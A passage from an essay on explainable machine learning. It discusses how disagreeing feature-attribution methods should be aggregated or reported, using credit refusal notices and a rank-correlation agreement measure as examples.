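A notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries if the reasons were chosen by Shapley value. A majority vote or an average of the three methods would select the same two. If the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off and the utilisation entry is a mistake, correcting it would reverse the refusal, but removing either the late payments or the inquiries alone would not. Because the notice doesn't mention utilisation, it gives the applicant no reason to check that entry.

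One purpose of these notices is to help people find errors and improve their applications, which Shanklin and colleagues see as a point against the Shapley ranking. They don't conclude that lenders should always rank factors by the effect of replacing each one. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, replacing one changes nothing, so neither would get any credit under that method. They are more definite that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short of it. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

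### What a single score hides

Suppose three explainers all give one feature a score of 0.5, but give another feature scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both features have a mean and median score of 0.5. Someone who sees only the aggregate will treat them alike, even though the second feature's scores differ by up to a factor of nine.

Some aggregates lower a feature's score when explainers disagree about it, so the reader can't tell a disputed feature from one that every explainer scored a little lower. With ε set to 0.5, AGG-Var gives the undisputed feature 1.0 and the disputed one about 0.6, but it would also give 0.6 to a feature that every explainer scored at 0.3. The sign penalty that Vascotto and colleagues use has the same problem.

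Printing the range beside the mean, as in 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9), is the simplest remedy, but it seems better to print each explainer's score with a few words on what it measures. A reader could easily mistake the range for a confidence interval. If the explainers share an error, the range may be narrow and wrong, as it might have been for the watermark. A wide range doesn't necessarily mean uncertainty about the model either, because Gradient and Integrated Gradients disagree about the three-feature function even though both are exact.

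Another option is a single warning number for the whole explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* proposes averaging the rank correlations between every pair of k equally accurate models:

R = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ ρ(φ⁽ⁱ⁾, φ⁽ʲ⁾)

Predictions with R below 0.5 had a 34 per cent probability of overlap in the top features, barely higher than for random lists. The paper calls R a heuristic without statistical guarantees, and its thresholds may not suit other data. The same formula works for several explainers of one model. For Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients on the three-feature function, the pairwise correlations are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so R is 0.17. This low value is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which features the explainers disagree about. A partial order does, but it leaves some pairs of features unranked.

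A high R also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of networks that detect disease in poultry from sound, points out that constant background noise can produce high agreement between models or explainers. It therefore tests whether the consensus exceeds chance. Passing this test rules out luck, but explainers that share an error can also agree far more often than chance.

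Someone who has to act on an explanation may have no use for ranges and warning numbers. A refusal letter has to name some reasons, and a clinician may have only a minute to read a chart. But shortening even an accurate explanation leaves information out. In the credit model of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the top five of 17 features account for only 67 per cent of the total SHAP attribution, so a list of those five omits about a third of it.

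But giving people one answer doesn't require averaging several. A lender that wants applicants to find mistakes can replace each factor in turn and name the ones whose replacement would reverse the refusal. The applicant gets a short and definite letter, and an auditor can still have the conflicting lists. The disagreement matters to applicants only if different lists would lead them to act differently. With room for four reasons, the notice in the example would name all four factors whichever method the lender used. With room for only two, the lender has to choose, and if it averages the scores, it chooses without deciding what the letter is for.
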